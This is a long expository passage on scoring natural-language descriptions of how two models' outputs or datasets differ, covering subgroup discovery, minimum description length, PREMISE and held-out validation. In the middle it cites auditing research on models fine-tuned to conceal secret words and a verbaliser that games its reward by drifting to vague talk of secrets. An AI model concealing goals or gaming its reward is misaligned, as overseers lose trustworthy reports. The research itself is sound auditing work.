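Oikarinen and colleagues show how much this step matters by adding 1 to every activation of the neurons in one of the bird-feature detectors, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to. Cosine similarity had been the best score at picking out the correct concepts in that network, but after the change it matched the neurons to very general concepts and became almost useless. The other scores didn't change. The researchers recommend correlation instead of cosine similarity.

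Researchers in subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining, have long subtracted the average in a similar way. Their aim, as Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD*, put it, is to describe subsets that are "sufficiently large and statistically unusual". A popular score, weighted relative accuracy, multiplies these two qualities. With $h$ for the description, the formula in *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) becomes

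$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(h) = P(h)\,\big[P(A \mid h) - P(A)\big].$$

Here $P(h)$ is the share of items across both datasets that match the description, $P(A \mid h)$ is the description's precision, and $P(A)$ is the base rate, the share of all items that come from A. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) calls the two factors generality and relative accuracy. Overly broad descriptions score low on relative accuracy, and overly narrow ones score low on generality.

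The pair matches 500 of the 2,000 responses with a precision of 0.90, so it scores 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.10. "Contains a table" on its own scores 0.16 × (0.94 − 0.50) = 0.07. "Is a response" matches every response, but its precision equals the base rate, so it scores 1 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.

These figures are exactly a quarter of the validities, 0.40, 0.28 and 0. That is no accident, because substituting the definitions gives

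$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(h) = P(A)\,\big[1 - P(A)\big]\,V(h),$$

and $P(A)[1 - P(A)]$ is the same for every description of the same two datasets. So a completeness score based on validity already contains the correction that this view asks for. Validity also falls in both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests even when the original description is imperfect. Deleting half of a description's matches at random halves its validity, and adding a random fraction $q$ of the remaining items multiplies it by $1 - q$. For the pair, deletion lowers it from 0.40 to 0.20, and adding a random third of the other responses lowers it to 0.27.

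There is little reason to expect a more ingenious formula to do much better. Fürnkranz and Flach, in *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics*, examined the scores used by a large family of rule-learning programs and found that all the common ones were equivalent to either precision or a weighted difference between the numbers of positive and negative examples a rule matches. Validity and weighted relative accuracy are both such differences. Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL*, give a general form that raises the number of matching items to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by a measure of how unusual those items are. Weighted relative accuracy uses a power of 1, and a lower power favours precise descriptions over broad ones, so the formula leaves open how much precision to give up for coverage.

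Validity does well here even though balanced accuracy, one of the scores that failed, is $(1 + V)/2$, the average of the share of A's items that match and the share of B's items that don't. The failure again comes from rare concepts. Suppose A consists of 1,000 responses and B of 1,000,000, and a description is true of all of A's responses and 1,000 of B's. Its validity is 0.999, although half of the responses it matches are from B.

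Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone using the description to find A's responses in the combined pile needs to know that half of the matches will be wrong. Validity is better for comparing two models because, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how many responses come from each model. When the two datasets are the same size, the two measures mostly agree, because a description that matches all of A can have half of its matches wrong only if it also matches all of B.

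### Words that appear whichever models one compares

A base rate calculated from A and B can't show that a method would have produced the same description for quite different models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* and added a control for it.

The researchers used a verbaliser, a model trained to put another language model's internal activity into words. They subtracted an original model's activity from that of a fine-tuned version reading the same prompt, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The fine-tuned versions came from an experiment on concealment, in which each of four original models had twenty versions, each trained to hide a different secret word. A good description of the difference would therefore name that word. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as planning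 a birthday party, and never mentioned the secret word.

The rate at which descriptions named the right word was encouraging, especially for the versions hiding "book" and "song". The researchers then counted how often the descriptions of each version contained the secret words of the other nineteen. Most words appeared far more often in descriptions of the version hiding them than in descriptions of any other, but "book" was an exception. When a version of Qwen2.5-7B was hiding a different word, "book" still appeared in at least one of four sampled descriptions 40% of the time. "Song" showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Much of the apparent success with these two words came from the verbaliser's tendency to produce them whatever the hidden word was. Blasi Núñez and colleagues advise comparing the description of any difference with descriptions of other fine-tuned models before interpreting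 it.

This off-target control applies the subtraction of a base rate to whole comparisons instead of single items. Where weighted relative accuracy compares how often items from A match a description with how often items in general do, the off-target control compares how often a description comes up for model A with how often it comes up for models in general. It would also work for descriptions of responses. Suppose "contains a table" has a validity of 0.28 for model A against B, and about the same for five other recent models against B. The description is true, but it identifies a habit of recent models, or perhaps the lack of one in B.

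Recurring phrases can also mislead readers of the descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the verbaliser three models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, then asked an AI agent to infer the training from the descriptions. Nearly every description began with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", but only some mentioned the subject of the training. The agent took the labels for the main finding. Its conclusions scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the best of the other methods.

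The result of the control depends on which other models it uses. All twenty versions were hiding a word, so "is keeping a secret" would describe every one of them correctly. That description would look as generic as "book" if the control used the other nineteen, but would stand out as the most important thing to know if it used models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes.

Results from the same research suggest that penalising one fault can encourage another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the verbaliser further, with a bonus for naming the right secret word. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B that it hadn't met in training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and most wrong words stayed below 2%. In a separate run they also subtracted points for each wrong secret word, as the view under discussion would recommend. The verbaliser named the right word more often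 at first, reaching about 45% within 100 training steps on the versions used for checking progress, but the rate then declined. Later in training, its descriptions turned increasingly to general talk of secrets, hints and guessing games. The researchers suggest this may be because wrong guesses were now heavily penalised and vague talk of concealment was safer. With a smaller bonus and no penalty, such talk appeared in nearly all descriptions, whatever the input. In both runs the reward also depended on how well a second model could reconstruct the activity from the description, so uninformative descriptions already lost some reward, but this didn't prevent the vague talk. These results don't show that a balanced score would fail in the same way.

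### Perfect precision and perfect coverage

Even a well-chosen score with an off-target control can't rule out a membership restatement, such as "was written by model A". If the verifier knows which model wrote each response, this description has a precision and coverage of 1, so its F1, IoU and correlation are also 1. Its weighted relative accuracy is 0.25, the highest possible value for two datasets of equal size. It also passes the off-target control, because it is false of every response from any other model. On the discovery sample, a list of all of A's responses scores just as well.

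A different way of combining precision and coverage wouldn't help. Suppose that every response from A began with a greeting and no response from B did. "Begins with a greeting" would then be an excellent description, and it would have a precision and coverage of 1, just like "was written by model A". Any formula that uses only those two numbers would give both descriptions the same score, so it couldn't reject the restatement without also rejecting the description about greetings.

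The tests that Oikarinen and colleagues propose can't detect the problem either. Each of their simulated neurons starts from a description that is true of exactly the inputs that activate it, and a score passes if it ranks that description above any narrower or broader version. "Activates this neuron" meets that standard perfectly, as does "was written by model A" when the task is to describe how two datasets differ.

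## The view that descriptions must pay for their length

"Begins with a greeting" and a list of all 1,000 of A's responses can have the same precision and coverage, but the first takes four words and the second about 300,000. Someone who reads the list has just read dataset A. This suggests that, whatever its precision and coverage, a description explains a difference only if stating it takes less space than it saves.

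Applying the rule requires measuring the description and the saving in the same unit. The minimum description length principle uses bits and selects the account that gives the shortest complete record of the data. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates the idea with a text that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times. One line of code can print that text, but a program that prints the same number of letters in random order has to contain the whole sequence.

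### The two-part code

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present such a record as a message from Alice to Bob. Bob already has the items, and Alice has to tell him their labels. In the running example, Bob has all 2,000 responses in random order, and Alice knows which model wrote each one. Without a description, she sends one bit per response, or 2,000 bits. Alternatively, she can first send a description $H$ and then use it to shorten the labels $D$. The length of her message is then

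$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the description length, the number of bits needed to state $H$ in a code they have agreed on, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the labels to someone who knows $H$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why the total can fall: a pattern that keeps recurring in the data goes into the first part once, instead of into the second part every time.

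The second part is short when the description makes the labels predictable. If Alice and Bob agree that an outcome has probability $p$, the best code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. Of the 500 responses that contain a table or decline the request, 450 come from A, so their labels cost about 235 bits. The other 1,500 responses split 550 to 950, which is close to even, so their labels cost 1,422 bits. The total is 1,657 bits instead of 2,000, and the pair is worth stating only if it takes fewer than about 343 bits. (Alice also has to tell Bob the two proportions, which takes 20 bits at most. The figures below leave this out.)

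The first part requires a code for descriptions. A crude one assigns a number to each of 50,000 English words, which takes 15.6 bits per word. "Contains a table or declines the request" has seven words and takes 109 bits. Even with those bits included, the pair shortens the total by 234 bits.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits saved on the labels | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a response" | 47 | 0 | −47 |
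| "contains a table" | 47 | 246 | 199 |
| the pair | 109 | 343 | 234 |
| the pair, or "ends with a question" | 187 | 428 | 241 |
| 40 topics more common in A by chance | 238 | 137 | −101 |
| all of A's responses | 1,994 | 2,000 | 6 |

Picking the 40 topics out of the 1,000 that Alice and Bob share takes 238 bits. Listing A's responses takes $\log_2 \binom{2000}{1000} \approx 1{,}994$ bits, because Bob already has the texts and Alice only needs to say which 1,000 of the 2,000 she means. The six bits this saves over labeling each response with one bit come from knowing that exactly half of the responses are A's, a fact Alice could use without any description.

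So a single sum, computed without new responses, rules out both long disjunctions and "is a response", which F1 and IoU ranked above the honest pair.

The same table shows a weakness of this view, which is that the choice of code can decide whether a description is kept. "Or ends with a question" is true and accounts for the last fifth of the difference, but it saves only 85 bits and takes 78 to state. If the code spelled descriptions out letter by letter, at 4.75 bits per character, those words would take 114 bits and a strict researcher would drop them. Galbrun remarks that the freedom to design a code lets researchers penalise the patterns they consider less useful, which can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale".

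The choice of code matters less as the data grow. With 20,000 responses, describing the closing questions would save 850 bits, and the description would still take only 78 or 114 bits, depending on the code. But in small samples, rare differences save too few bits to justify a description. Suppose 1% of A's responses, and none of B's, show some bad habit. In a sample of 1,000 responses from each model, naming the habit saves 10 bits, which is less than it takes to encode a single word. A three-word description would save more bits than it uses only with about 5,000 responses from each model.

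Completeness can also be measured in bits. *Theory as data compression* replaces the reduction in prediction error with compression, so that completeness becomes the share of the available compression that a model achieves. Suppose the four types of response in the running example (tables, refusals, closing questions and all the rest) contain all the available information about the source. The best possible code then records the labels in 1,545 bits, so 455 bits of compression are available. The pair achieves 75% of that, or 51% after subtracting the bits needed to encode its seven words. Its completeness is 80% when measured as validity divided by total variation distance.

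### Why a short description is unlikely to fit by chance

The penalty for length is more than a matter of taste because short descriptions are scarce. A code that Bob can decode without ambiguity can contain at most $2^L$ descriptions of $L$ bits or fewer. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which requires the code lengths $\ell$ of all possible descriptions to satisfy $\sum 2^{-\ell} \le 1$, so each short code uses up a large part of that limit.

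Now suppose that the labels mean nothing, and that someone assigned each of $n$ responses to A or B by tossing a coin. Any particular description matches all $n$ labels with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that at least one of the $2^L$ short descriptions does so is therefore at most

$$2^L \times 2^{-n} = 2^{L-n}.$$

For a description of 109 bits and 2,000 labels, this is $2^{-1891}$. For the list of A's responses it is about 1 in 56, which is the chance that 2,000 fair coin tosses give exactly 1,000 heads.

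The argument also applies to descriptions that don't match every label, as honest ones rarely do. There are $2^n$ ways to label the responses, and at most $2^{n-k}$ of them can have a complete record that is $k$ bits shorter than $n$. The chance that random labels allow a net saving of $k$ bits is therefore at most $2^{-k}$, however many descriptions the proposer tried. The pair's net saving is at least 214 bits after allowing for the proportions, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The list of 40 chance topics has a negative net saving, so its validity of 0.24 is not evidence of a difference. If those topics really were more common in A, the list would save about 1,370 bits on ten times as much data, ten times its current saving and easily more than its own length. A list chosen by chance from the larger sample would still save only about 150 bits.

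The same counting supports a guarantee about new items. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version in which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the shortest rule that fits all $n$ examples, with a length of $L$ bits, has an error rate of at most $(L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ on further examples from the same source. If a 109-bit description fitted all 2,000 labels, one could be 95% confident that it would mislabel fewer than 4% of new responses.

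But the same researchers show that the shortest rule may be a list. In their example, a string of zeros and ones qualifies if it consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "is 01 or 0011" is correct for all strings of up to four symbols and can take fewer bits than the general rule, so a method that penalizes length may select it, although it is wrong about every longer string that qualifies. A general description is shorter than a list only when there are enough cases to make the list long, which is usually true with 1,000 responses per model but not with ten.

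### Word patterns that describe a classifier's errors

Researchers in data mining turned this principle into working programs well before language models could propose descriptions. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) built one called PREMISE, described in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*. It treats the inputs a classifier got wrong and those it got right as two datasets, and looks for combinations of words that are more common in one than in the other. A pattern can require several words and allow alternatives, such as "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour".

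PREMISE reverses the roles of labels and texts. The receiver knows which inputs the classifier got wrong, and the sender has to transmit the words. If a pattern occurs in $m$ of $n$ texts, saying which ones takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{m}$ bits. Alternatively, the sender can deal with the two datasets separately, at a cost of

$$\log_2 \binom{n_A}{m_A} + \log_2 \binom{n_B}{m_B}$$

bits, which is cheaper if the pattern is much more common in one of them. If "contains a table" were a word pattern, picking out its 320 matches among all 2,000 responses would take 1,263 bits. Picking out 300 among A's and 20 among B's would take 1,014. The saving of 249 bits is almost the same as the 246 bits that the description saved when Alice was sending labels. This is no coincidence, since a description reveals as much about the source as the source reveals about the description.

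The sender must also encode the number of patterns, the number of parts in each, and the words each contains, which reduces this saving. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, naming one word takes about 14.5 bits. A redundant pattern adds bits without shortening the rest of the message, so it is left out.

There are far too many possible sets of patterns to try them all, so PREMISE starts with single words and builds from there. In each round, it considers adding a word, pairing two words, extending a pattern by a word or merging two patterns. It discards any candidate whose difference between the two datasets is not statistically significant (a p-value of 0.01 or more in Fisher's exact test), then adds the remaining candidate that shortens the message most. It stops when no candidate shortens the message. To find alternatives such as "color" and "colour", it considers only words that a separate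 language model places close together in meaning.

Hedderich and colleagues tried PREMISE on a classifier that marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. The classifier had an F1 of 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on but only 0.61 on a broader collection. From 16,000 sentences of that collection, PREMISE produced 190 patterns, whereas ANCHORS, a method that explains one error at a time, produced 4,100, many of them redundant or overly specific. Some of the 190 were easy to interpret. For example, the patterns "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led the researchers to Bible excerpts in which nobody had marked any names, so the problem was in the data.

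The researchers then tested whether the patterns were useful. They took the 50 patterns that saved the most bits, drew five training sentences containing each, and trained the classifier further on those sentences. Its F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.67, averaged over 20 repetitions. The same procedure with randomly chosen sentences raised it to only 0.62. Few methods for describing differences have passed a test in which somebody acts on the descriptions and measures the result.

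Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, applied PREMISE to the outputs of language models. When asked for a story about a doctor, one model made the doctor female in 73% of cases. When the prompt named the doctor Smith, 99% were male, and PREMISE detected this difference as the pattern "He, he". When they replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, more than 60% of the stories now mentioned oatmeal for breakfast.

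To measure reliability, the researchers also planted known differences in generated texts. When the differences were phrases of several words, PREMISE had an F1 of 0.37, and every other method that could handle the data scored 0. Most of PREMISE's misses were partial. For example, it found "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" but not the "I" and "you" of the same phrase. With credit for partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7.

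In another test, the doctors were male in 50% of one set of stories and 80% of the other. GPT-4o and a simple word-counting method found this difference with 10 stories per set, while PREMISE missed it with 10 and found it with 50. PREMISE also missed a shift from 50% to 60%. One would expect this from a method that reports a difference only when there is enough data to justify the added length of describing it, though the significance test may have contributed.

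### Subgroup lists

PREMISE describes texts by the words they contain. For data in tables, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*, choose subgroups by description length. Their output is an ordered list, in which each description applies only to items that none of the earlier ones matched. For a dataset of 101 animals, their program produced this list:

| Order | Description | Animals | What they are |
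|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no backbone | 18 | 56% other invertebrates, 44% bugs |
| 2 | doesn't breathe | 14 | 93% fish |
| 3 | has feathers | 20 | all birds |
| 4 | gives no milk | 8 | half reptiles, half amphibians |
| 5 | has no feathers | 41 | all mammals |

Finding the best list is intractable (NP-hard), so the program adds one subgroup at a time, choosing the one that shortens the record most. The researchers proved that this choice is equivalent to a statistical test. The number of bits saved in describing the data measures how strongly the subgroup differs from the whole dataset, and the number needed to state the subgroup acts as a penalty for having tried many candidates. The 238 bits for picking 40 topics out of 1,000 are the same kind of penalty. Across 54 datasets, the program produced better and shorter lists than earlier methods, and its lists held up better on unseen data.

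Part of this brevity depends on the order. "Has no feathers" picks out mammals only because the first four descriptions have removed the insects, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Someone who reads the fifth line alone would learn something false. The description is still true or false of a single animal, but its apparent meaning comes from the rest of the list. A code that lets one description depend on others can produce a shorter message that is harder to understand one part at a time.

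### The fewest tags

A simpler way to penalize length is to count tags. Suppose each item has tags, and a descriptor for a group is a set of tags that includes at least one tag from every item in the group. For a group of photographs, "baby, bicycle or dog" is a descriptor if every photograph shows at least one of the three. The shortest descriptor is the one with the fewest tags.

*Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* (Downey and Ravi, 2025) explains that finding the description with the fewest tags is the same as a problem called minimum hitting set. Earlier work established that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that solves every large case quickly. One can use an exact solver on small datasets. On large ones, repeatedly picking the tag that covers the most remaining items is fast but may use more tags than necessary.

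The problem becomes harder when several groups need descriptors at once and no two groups may share a tag. In *Efficient Algorithms for Generating Provably Near-Optimal Cluster Descriptors for Explainability*, Sambaturu, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved that no fast method can then guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the fewest tags, unless P = NP, even for two groups and at most three tags per item. This is because a method with such a guarantee would also decide whether suitable descriptors exist, which is itself NP-hard.

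Sambaturu and colleagues therefore relax the coverage requirement. Their algorithm uses at most twice the minimum number of tags and guarantees, with high probability, at least an eighth of the required coverage in each group. It did much better than this in their experiments. Their proofs also give a practical reason not to require complete coverage, because including the last few items can make an otherwise manageable search intractable.

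Downey and Ravi also consider descriptors with two parts, an "and of ors". For example, every photograph in a group might show a baby or a dog, and also a car or a house. They find the first part as before, delete its tags from all the items, and run the same search for the second, which takes about twice as long in total. Each tag added to an "or" makes the description broader, but adding a second part with "and" narrows it. For one group of films, the first part was "above-median earnings", and the second was that each film had an above-median budget, length or rating, or came out in the 2010s or 2020s.

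The exact solver also returned some empty descriptors. Downey and Ravi had tagged university subjects by whether each figure, such as graduates' extra earnings, was above or below the median. For the largest group of subjects, the shortest descriptor was "extra earnings below the median, or above the median". For two of the four groups of films, it was "rating below the median, or above the median". These descriptors use only two tags and cover every item in the group, but they give the reader no information about it. Downey and Ravi solved the immediate problem by keeping only the more common tag of each opposing pair.

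In *Towards Practical Explainability with Cluster Descriptors*, Liu, Tyagin and colleagues (2022) point out that any method that minimises the number of tags will favour the most frequent ones, because each covers many items. On Twitter, a handful of hashtags account for a large share of use, so the shortest descriptors would consist of hashtags that users everywhere share. They therefore add a penalty that grows with how common the chosen tags are, even though this makes the descriptors longer.

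In terms of the two-part code, counting tags keeps $L(H)$ but replaces $L(D \mid H)$ with a coverage requirement. "Above or below the median" is then chosen because it is short, although it would save no bits in sending the labels. Similarly, if a proposer had to describe all of A's responses in at most five words, "is helpful and clear" would be preferred to "contains a table or declines the request", which is two words too long. A word limit therefore can't replace a length penalty, which has to be weighed against a saving that depends on telling A from B.

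### Restatements are short

The main objection to this view is that "was written by model A" is short too. It takes 78 bits in the crude word code, and perhaps 20 in a code that reserves short messages for common phrases. If the verifier knows which model wrote each response, this description removes all uncertainty about the labels and saves 2,000 bits, for a net saving of 1,922 to 1,980 bits. That is about eight times the net saving of the honest pair. Only 455 bits of compression are available from the texts, so the membership restatement beats any honest description when judged by length and fit alone.

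This would not work in the original story about Alice and Bob. If Alice tells Bob that model A wrote some of the responses, he can't work out which ones, so she still has to send all 2,000 labels. The saving appears only because the score uses the answers of a verifier who knows more than Bob. A strict two-part code would limit the verifier to what Bob knows. That amounts to blinding, which is a separate proposal with its own evidence.

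Another possibility is to charge for flexibility instead of words. *Theory as data compression* does this for economic models. It compares two theories of choice under risk that each have two adjustable numbers, so that a simple count would treat them as equally complex. One of them can nevertheless imitate a much wider range of behaviour. In simulated data from the less flexible theory, standard criteria that count adjustable numbers identified the right theory 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A charge for flexibility raised this to 99%. In bits, the charge is

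$$\log_2 \sum_{u} P_{\text{best}(u)}(u),$$

where the sum runs over every dataset $u$ that one might have observed, and $P_{\text{best}(u)}(u)$ is the probability that the model gives to $u$ when someone adjusts it to fit $u$ as well as possible.

Applied to descriptions, this would penalize "is better" heavily. A lenient verifier who knows the sources can find a reading of "is better" that fits any labelling of the 2,000 responses. Each of the $2^{2000}$ labellings therefore gets a probability of 1 under some reading, so the penalty is 2,000 bits, which cancels the entire saving. "Was written by model A" gets the same penalty, because an informed verifier would have agreed with it whatever the labels had been. The penalty is difficult to calculate because it depends on how the verifier would have answered if the labels had been different. One way to find out would be to shuffle the labels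 that the verifier sees and ask again.

Neither remedy deals with a label that appears in the item itself, such as the date at the top of a news article. Bob can apply the 62-bit description "contains news from 2008" himself and sort the articles perfectly, and the description would fail on shuffled labels, as a legitimate description should. To reject it, we need a reason to say that some properties don't count as explanations, however short their names are.

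### Lewis's made-up predicate

The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, faced a similar problem with laws of nature. On his account, a law is a regularity that belongs to the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity against information content. This is close to the two-part code, where simplicity corresponds to a small $L(H)$ and information content to a small $L(D \mid H)$.

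Lewis saw that the trade-off between simplicity and strength disappears if any vocabulary is allowed. For any system $S$, however complex, we can introduce a predicate $F$ that is true of all and only the things in worlds where $S$ holds. The system then reduces to the axiom $\forall x\, Fx$, "everything is $F$". Since any system can be made this simple, the best system is the one that contains every truth. Every regularity would then be a law, even the accidental ones, and Lewis considered that plainly wrong.

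$F$ counts as a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that Lewis held that every set of things has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set. In the running example, "is one of the 1,000 responses in dataset A" is as much a property as "contains a table". One could call it "glorp" and describe the difference between the models in two words, "is glorp".

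Lewis replied that the axioms may use only words for perfectly natural properties, the ones that make for real similarity between things and that physicists try to discover. He admitted that it was still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but thought the problem was no longer hopeless. The restriction is controversial. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* examines versions of the account that do without perfectly natural properties, and tries to adapt Lewis's other theories in the same way.

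For descriptions of datasets, part of the reply follows from the coding story. Alice and Bob have to agree on their code before they see the labels. If "glorp" isn't in their dictionary, Alice has to define it by listing the 1,000 responses, which takes 1,994 bits. Once its definition is counted, a made-up predicate is therefore no shorter than the list it abbreviates.

A fixed vocabulary restricts descriptions further. PREMISE can only use words that occur in the texts, and tag methods can only use tags that somebody chose in advance. PREMISE therefore can't express "was written by model A", and tag methods can only do so if someone made it a tag. The restriction does roughly what natural properties do for Lewis, but it also excludes useful descriptions. The pattern "he, he" doesn't state that the doctors are now men, and no combination of words from the texts means "clarifies ambiguities".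 Researchers began using language models as proposers because they can suggest properties that nobody had put on a list. The restriction also lets some uninformative descriptions through, since a word pattern can still be a date.

The more flexible option is to use a language model as the code. The model assigns every sentence a probability, and $-\log_2$ of that probability is the sentence's description length in bits. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) does this for prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to sort images into classes. These prompts are similar to descriptions that a verifier applies. The paper derives a bound on a prompt's error rate on new images. The bound is lower for prompts that sort the known images well and have high probability under a language model.

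A code of this kind helps most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that treating them all as equally likely can make such bounds vacuous for small samples. In the running example, with 50 responses from each model, the labels take only 100 bits to encode, so a seven-word description that takes 109 bits could never save more bits than it uses, even if it separated the models perfectly. If a language model gave each word an average probability of 1 in 100, the same description would take 47 bits and could save more than that.

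Lewis might have had some sympathy for using a language model's code to measure length, since he thought that any language has words mostly for properties that are not too unnatural. Such a code makes "glorp" long and "contains a table" short, as it should. But its lengths depend on how likely people are to say something, and people often say who wrote a text or when. "Was written by model A" is fluent English, so its code is short, and shorter still if the prompt has just mentioned model A. Vague praise such as "is clear and helpful" also has a short code, although this helps only if the description also saves bits on the labels.

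Adjusting the code would not help either. When the verifier knows the sources, "was written by model A" would rank below the honest pair only if it took more than 1,766 bits to encode, or about 350 bits per word. At that rate the pair would take about 2,470 bits. Only a code that singled out the restatement could reject it and keep the pair, and its designer would already have to know which descriptions are restatements.

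## The view that descriptions must hold on new data and in new settings

Penalizing long descriptions guards against chance fits, because there are too few short descriptions for one to fit a large sample by luck. A more direct check is to collect new responses and see whether the description still separates the two models. On this view, a description informs the reader only if it is general, and it is general if it works on items that were not used to find it.

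This check needs no agreed code. Once a researcher has fixed a description's wording, testing it on new items is an ordinary survey. The margin of error depends on the number of items, not on the description's length or how the proposer arrived at it.

### A list of 40 cases on new responses

Suppose the proposer in the running example sees 40 responses from each model and writes one narrow case for each of A's: "recommends a cast-iron pot for sourdough, or gives the train fare from Lisbon to Porto", and so on until the list has 40 cases. Each case fits about one response in 1,000 from either model. The table compares the list with the honest pair, "contains a table" or "declines the request". (The numbers are again invented.)

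| | Discovery: A | Discovery: B | Validity | Held-out: A | Held-out: B | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 narrow cases | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1.00 | 20 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 0 |
| the honest pair | 18 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.40 | 225 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 0.40 |

On the held-out data, the list's coverage falls from 1 to 0.04, its precision from 1 to 0.50 and its validity from 1 to 0. The pair's scores don't change. With 500 responses from each model, the margin of error on the pair's validity is about 0.05, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

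A list that fails on new responses may still reflect a real difference. If 12 of A's 40 responses contained tables, the proposer may have written "gives a table of bread flours" for one and "gives a table of visa fees" for another. New responses rarely contain those particular tables, so the list fails even though the difference in table use is real. A researcher who notices that all twelve contain tables can write "contains a table" instead, but then has to test that description on further responses, because the researcher chose its wording after seeing the failed test.

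*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* follows this practice, proposing descriptions from 1,000 prompts and scoring them on 500 others. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the researchers checked one score by searching the responses for table markup. They found that the share of responses with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The judge model had found that the description about tables applied to 11.4% of the held-out prompts, which is reasonably close.

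### New items are not new settings

Held-out responses usually come from the same source as the discovery sample. Testing a description on them shows whether it fit the discovery sample by luck, but not whether it depends on something peculiar to that sample's source.

Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, give an example from speeches in the US Congress between 2005 and 2007. An earlier method, HypotheSAEs, picked out "I ask unanimous consent" as one of the best signs that a speaker was Republican. But the phrase comes mainly from whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. More speeches from the same collection would have confirmed the finding, but the association reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

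Sengupta and colleagues' system found the same correlation at first. One of its two AI agents then suggested that the session might be responsible, and the other added the session to the regression. The phrase no longer predicted the party, so the system rejected it.

Their results for whole sets of descriptions are less consistent. On six tasks, such as detecting deception or predicting which of two arguments is more persuasive, they measured accuracy both on new items from the same source and on items from another source, period or subject. With GPT-4o making the predictions, accuracy was one to four percentage points lower in the new setting on four tasks and about seven points higher on the other two. A new setting can be easier, and an average over many descriptions can hide one that reverses, so testing each description separately in each setting is safer.

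### Descriptions that pass and still miss the point

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* does this for a model and an altered version of it. The researchers sort a bank of prompts into groups on similar subjects, called contexts. One bank contains statements about attitudes and traits, already sorted into 135 groups. In another, the models complete 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences, which the researchers grouped by similarity.

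The prompts in each context are then split into two sets, with all responses to a prompt in the same set, since two responses to one prompt can be nearly identical. The proposer reads about 20 responses per model from one set and writes a single description of how the models differ. A judge model that isn't told which model wrote each response rates responses from the other set, from 0 to 100, on how well they match what the description attributes to one model rather than the other.

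A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the ratings, then checks whether the judge did better than chance. This amounts to asking whether the AUC exceeds 0.5. With $N$ ratings, half for each model, chance alone moves the AUC by about $1/\sqrt{3N}$ in a typical test, or 0.065 for 80 ratings. At the usual 5% level, about seven of 135 worthless descriptions would pass. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which arranges the p-values of all $M$ descriptions from smallest to largest and finds the last position $i$ at which

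$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q.$$

It accepts every description up to that position. This is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false, at or below $q$, here 5%. If only one of 135 descriptions passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 108 pass, the weakest can have a p-value as high as 0.04.

Finally, the researchers calculate a second AUC for each accepted description on held-out prompts from the other contexts. A description that works only in the context where the proposer found it will have a much lower AUC on these prompts.

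In the experiment with 36 planted personas, the researchers gave the altered model each persona in turn and looked for it in the 35 contexts about other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with an AUC of 0.94 in their own context and 0.88 in the others. But only 65% of the contexts produced a description that named the planted persona.

| Description | AUC in its own context | AUC in other contexts |
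|---|---|---|
| names the planted persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| does not name it | 0.90 | 0.82 |

New settings separated the two groups better than new items did, by 0.10 instead of 0.06. But 0.82 is still high, because the less specific traits that the other descriptions mentioned really did distinguish the models in almost every context. (The 65% is approximate. A judge model decided whether each description named the persona, and on a sample of 60 it agreed with two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time. They agreed with each other 77% of the time.)

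The share also varied greatly between personas. The wish to influence the world appeared in 88% of contexts, atheism in 48% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%. The researchers suggest that the model was reluctant to express opposition to LGBTQ rights at all, and that it expressed atheism mainly when the prompts touched on related questions.

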